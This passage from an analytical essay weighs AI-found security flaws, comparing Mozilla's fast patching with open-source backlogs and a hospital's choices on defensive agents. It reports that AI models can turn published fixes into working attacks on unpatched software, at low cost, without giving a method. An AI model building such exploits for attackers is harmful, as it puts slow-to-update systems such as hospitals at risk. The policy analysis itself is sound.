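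The best evidence for their reply comes from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. After gaining access to Mythos Preview, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined (about 420), according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits better models and Mozilla's improved methods for directing them and filtering their results. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* says defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively."

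Mozilla is an unusual defender, though, because it has its own security staff, controls its own code and was prepared to put other work aside. Other companies that control their code have also moved quickly. Anthropic says its customers used another of its models to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. It says this was faster than open-source repair mainly because the companies were fixing their own software.

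Open-source projects, whose code anyone can use and volunteers often maintain, have had much more trouble keeping up. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to such projects and knew of 97 fixes, according to a message archived by Openwall (2026). By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws across 680 projects. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of them and fixed 629. The share with a known fix doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without one rose from 1,499 to 4,458. Between those dates, Anthropic reported an average of about 150 flaws a week and maintainers fixed about 23.

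Recent reports account for only part of the backlog. By 2 November, maintainers had had more than five months to fix the flaws reported by 22 May. Even if all 629 fixes were for those flaws, 61% of the flaws would still have had no known fix. The two-week average for fixing a serious flaw covers only fixed flaws, so it is a poor guide to how long a typical reported flaw stays open.

The flaws counted here include minor ones, and some may be false alarms because Anthropic sent 3,225 reports directly to maintainers without an independent check. Anthropic may also have missed fixes that maintainers didn't announce. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found the data suspicious and criticised the company for withholding details. But if a third of the apparently unfixed flaws were false alarms or already fixed, nearly 3,000 would remain.

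Too few people are available to check and fix the flaws that AI finds. Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws by November, and outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of them. Some maintainers had already asked Anthropic in May to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to write fixes. Giving these projects another tool for finding flaws would mostly add to the backlog, so governments that want to encourage defensive AI would do better to pay for checking and repair.

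Users also have to install a fix, and Anthropic warns that its count of fixes doesn't show how many people have done so. A published fix can help attackers, since it reveals what was wrong with the earlier version. Anthropic and Epoch AI have both shown that AI models can use this information to build working attacks on software that hasn't been updated. Epoch AI did it with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, for about $1,000 per attack. The faster suppliers publish fixes, the more often a hospital that is slow to install them is exposed in this way.

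A hospital can benefit from its suppliers' use of AI without using agents itself. If its browser updates automatically, it gets Mozilla's fixes without its managers having to decide anything. Medical equipment is harder to update, because staff may have to check that an update won't interfere with patient care. For that equipment, the hospital's ordinary update procedures may matter more than how soon it adopts AI.

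To detect an attack in progress, however, the hospital has to run the defence itself. An AI tool that only reads security logs needs few permissions, so a cautious hospital could start using it early. An agent that disconnects infected machines would respond faster, but a mistake could cut off equipment that a patient depends on. Here the access condition gives the hospital a good reason to wait, even though waiting leaves it more exposed to attackers.
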